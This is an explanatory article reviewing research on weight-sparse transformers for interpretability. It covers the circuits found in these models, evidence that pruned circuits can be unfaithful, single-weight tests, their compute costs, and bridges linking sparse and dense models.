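Throughout the training data, coordinate 83 is generally positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The researchers chose it as an especially clear example, and they also found coordinates that respond to more than one thing.

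A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens and writes the result to coordinate 1249, and a later head checks whether this average is high enough. If the model works this way, a very long nested list should dilute the average and cause a mistake, which happened in both the circuit and the complete model. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused a mistake, as expected. This is stronger evidence than a coherent set of top examples, because the description predicted errors before anyone had seen them.

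Averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with similar overall loss. Part of this difference arises because almost every possible connection between two nodes in a dense model counts as an edge, so a dense circuit would have more edges even with the same number of nodes.

### Can the circuits be trusted?

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison on models trained on simple stories, counting nodes instead of edges. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, so their advantage is not just an effect of counting edges. On the third task, only some sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

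But Drori also found that pruning can produce circuits the original model does not use. In one test, the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, a rule with no basis in English. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed this rule more than 95 per cent of the time. The ordinary task of choosing between "he" and "she" needed about ten nodes.

Some nodes also changed their meaning. One node was negative on female names in a circuit but positive on male names in the complete model. Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged…", where the next word should be "him". Drori pruned on sentences that paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun that does not match the second name. Many of these circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender, although the complete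 model was right 81 per cent of the time.

Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori's circuits also set deleted nodes to zero. Using average values instead, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given larger but more faithful circuits, Drori thinks. In either case, the meaning of a coordinate has to come from its behaviour in the complete model.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) test one weight at a time instead of pruning. They set a weight to zero, find the tokens where the predictions change most, and ask a language model for a short rule that describes those tokens. Then they restore the weight only where the rule applies and, separately, only where it doesn't. To pass, the rule must apply to no more than half of all tokens, and the first restoration must recover at least 75 per cent of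 the weight's effect and the second at most 25 per cent. For example, one weight in the Python model matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

Rules passed reliably on new text for 15 per cent of the non-zero weights in the Python model and 9.6 per cent in Drori's sparse story model, compared with 1.5 per cent for a dense story model with the same architecture and 0.4 per cent for Pythia-70M. Single weights tend to matter less in dense models, which makes their effects harder to measure, but the sparse models also had higher pass rates among weights with effects of similar size. The method leaves most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models unexplained, though it can only express rules about nearby tokens and so may miss weights with more abstract roles.

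### Does alignment help the task?

Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers, so they gain little from zeros scattered through a matrix. The researchers do not expect the method to produce a frontier model, and they have had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

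Limiting the number of active neurons reduces predictive accuracy less than one might expect. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small models and fitted a formula to the losses. According to the formula, keeping the same loss while cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires an MLP block only about 2.3 times as wide.

These drawbacks come from sparsity, so they aren't evidence about whether alignment with particular axes is itself good or bad for a network. Srivastava and colleagues found that image classifiers rewarded for matching a reference network's axes were more accurate than those rewarded for avoiding them. Their statistical tests compared 20 networks for each layer. If they tested five layers of one architecture and four of the other, those comparisons account for all 180 networks, and no group was trained without either reward. Without such a group, we can't tell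 whether rewarding matches raised accuracy or rewarding avoidance lowered it. To separate the effect of the axes from that of the rest of the reference network's solution, one could reward some networks for matching a rotated copy of its activations, which would have the same geometry but different axes.

Bird, however, reports preliminary evidence that reconstruction error is higher in networks whose activations cluster around the axes. Both results can be right, because some choices of axes may suit the task of a network with elementwise functions better than others, even if the network would do better still without any favoured axes. But Bird warns that a function that works well elementwise may not work well in its isotropic form.

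Robinson and Bonner found specialised coordinates in vision transformers, in layers with no elementwise function at their output. This finding is not evidence either way, because they measured agreement with a brain rather than accuracy on a task.

### Do sparse models explain ordinary ones?

A sparse model might be easy to understand because it solves problems differently from the dense models people use. Its circuits would then reveal little about those models. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a comment from the project, describes the need to train new models as a downside, accepted because training them this way makes the circuits so clean.

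One indirect reply is that sparse and dense models tend to have high loss on the same tokens. Across tokens, the correlation between their losses was 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two dense models trained from different seeds. But two models can have high loss on the same tokens and still process them differently.

*Bridges* link the models more directly. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside maps that translate its stream vectors into those of an existing dense model and back. They trained the pair to predict well when a computation began in one model and finished in the other. The translation to the sparse side is a matrix followed by a function that keeps only the largest values, so a bridge works like a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's residual coordinates. If the dense stream were rotated, changing the bridge's matrices could cancel the rotation. The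 bridge therefore gives meaning to directions in the dense model without relying on that model's native axes.

To test this, the researchers gave both models a double-quoted string. They changed one coordinate of the sparse model to its value for a single-quoted string and translated the change into the dense model's stream. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both results are preliminary. As the dispute over distributed alignment search showed, a direction can also control the output without being the one the model normally uses.

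Other comparisons suggest that sparsity reorganises the computation. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) starts from trained models such as GPT-2 and makes their attention sparse. Across tasks, about 40 to 50 per cent of the connections in the sparse circuits matched the strongest ones in the dense model. This overlap is greater than chance, but the circuits still differ substantially. The paper presents this reorganisation as the aim of the method, since the original circuits were too spread out to interpret.

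Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP block to imitate one of their sparse blocks. Each dense neuron ended up combining about 150 sparse neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. This shows how a dense layer can compress a larger sparse one. It is still unknown whether ordinary dense layers are also compressed versions of larger sparse networks, because this dense block was trained specifically to imitate a sparse one.

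They also used their sparse model to test tools that researchers apply to dense ones. Each neuron in the sparse model adds a known direction to the stream, so a sparse autoencoder trained on the block's output should recover those directions. The average cosine between a true direction and the closest learned one was only 0.47. A *transcoder*, which learns to predict the block's output from its input, reached 0.71.

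A useful next test for bridges would be to train several sparse models from different seeds against the same dense model. If their coordinates translated into the same dense directions, those directions would more likely belong to the dense model than to the sparse model used to find them.
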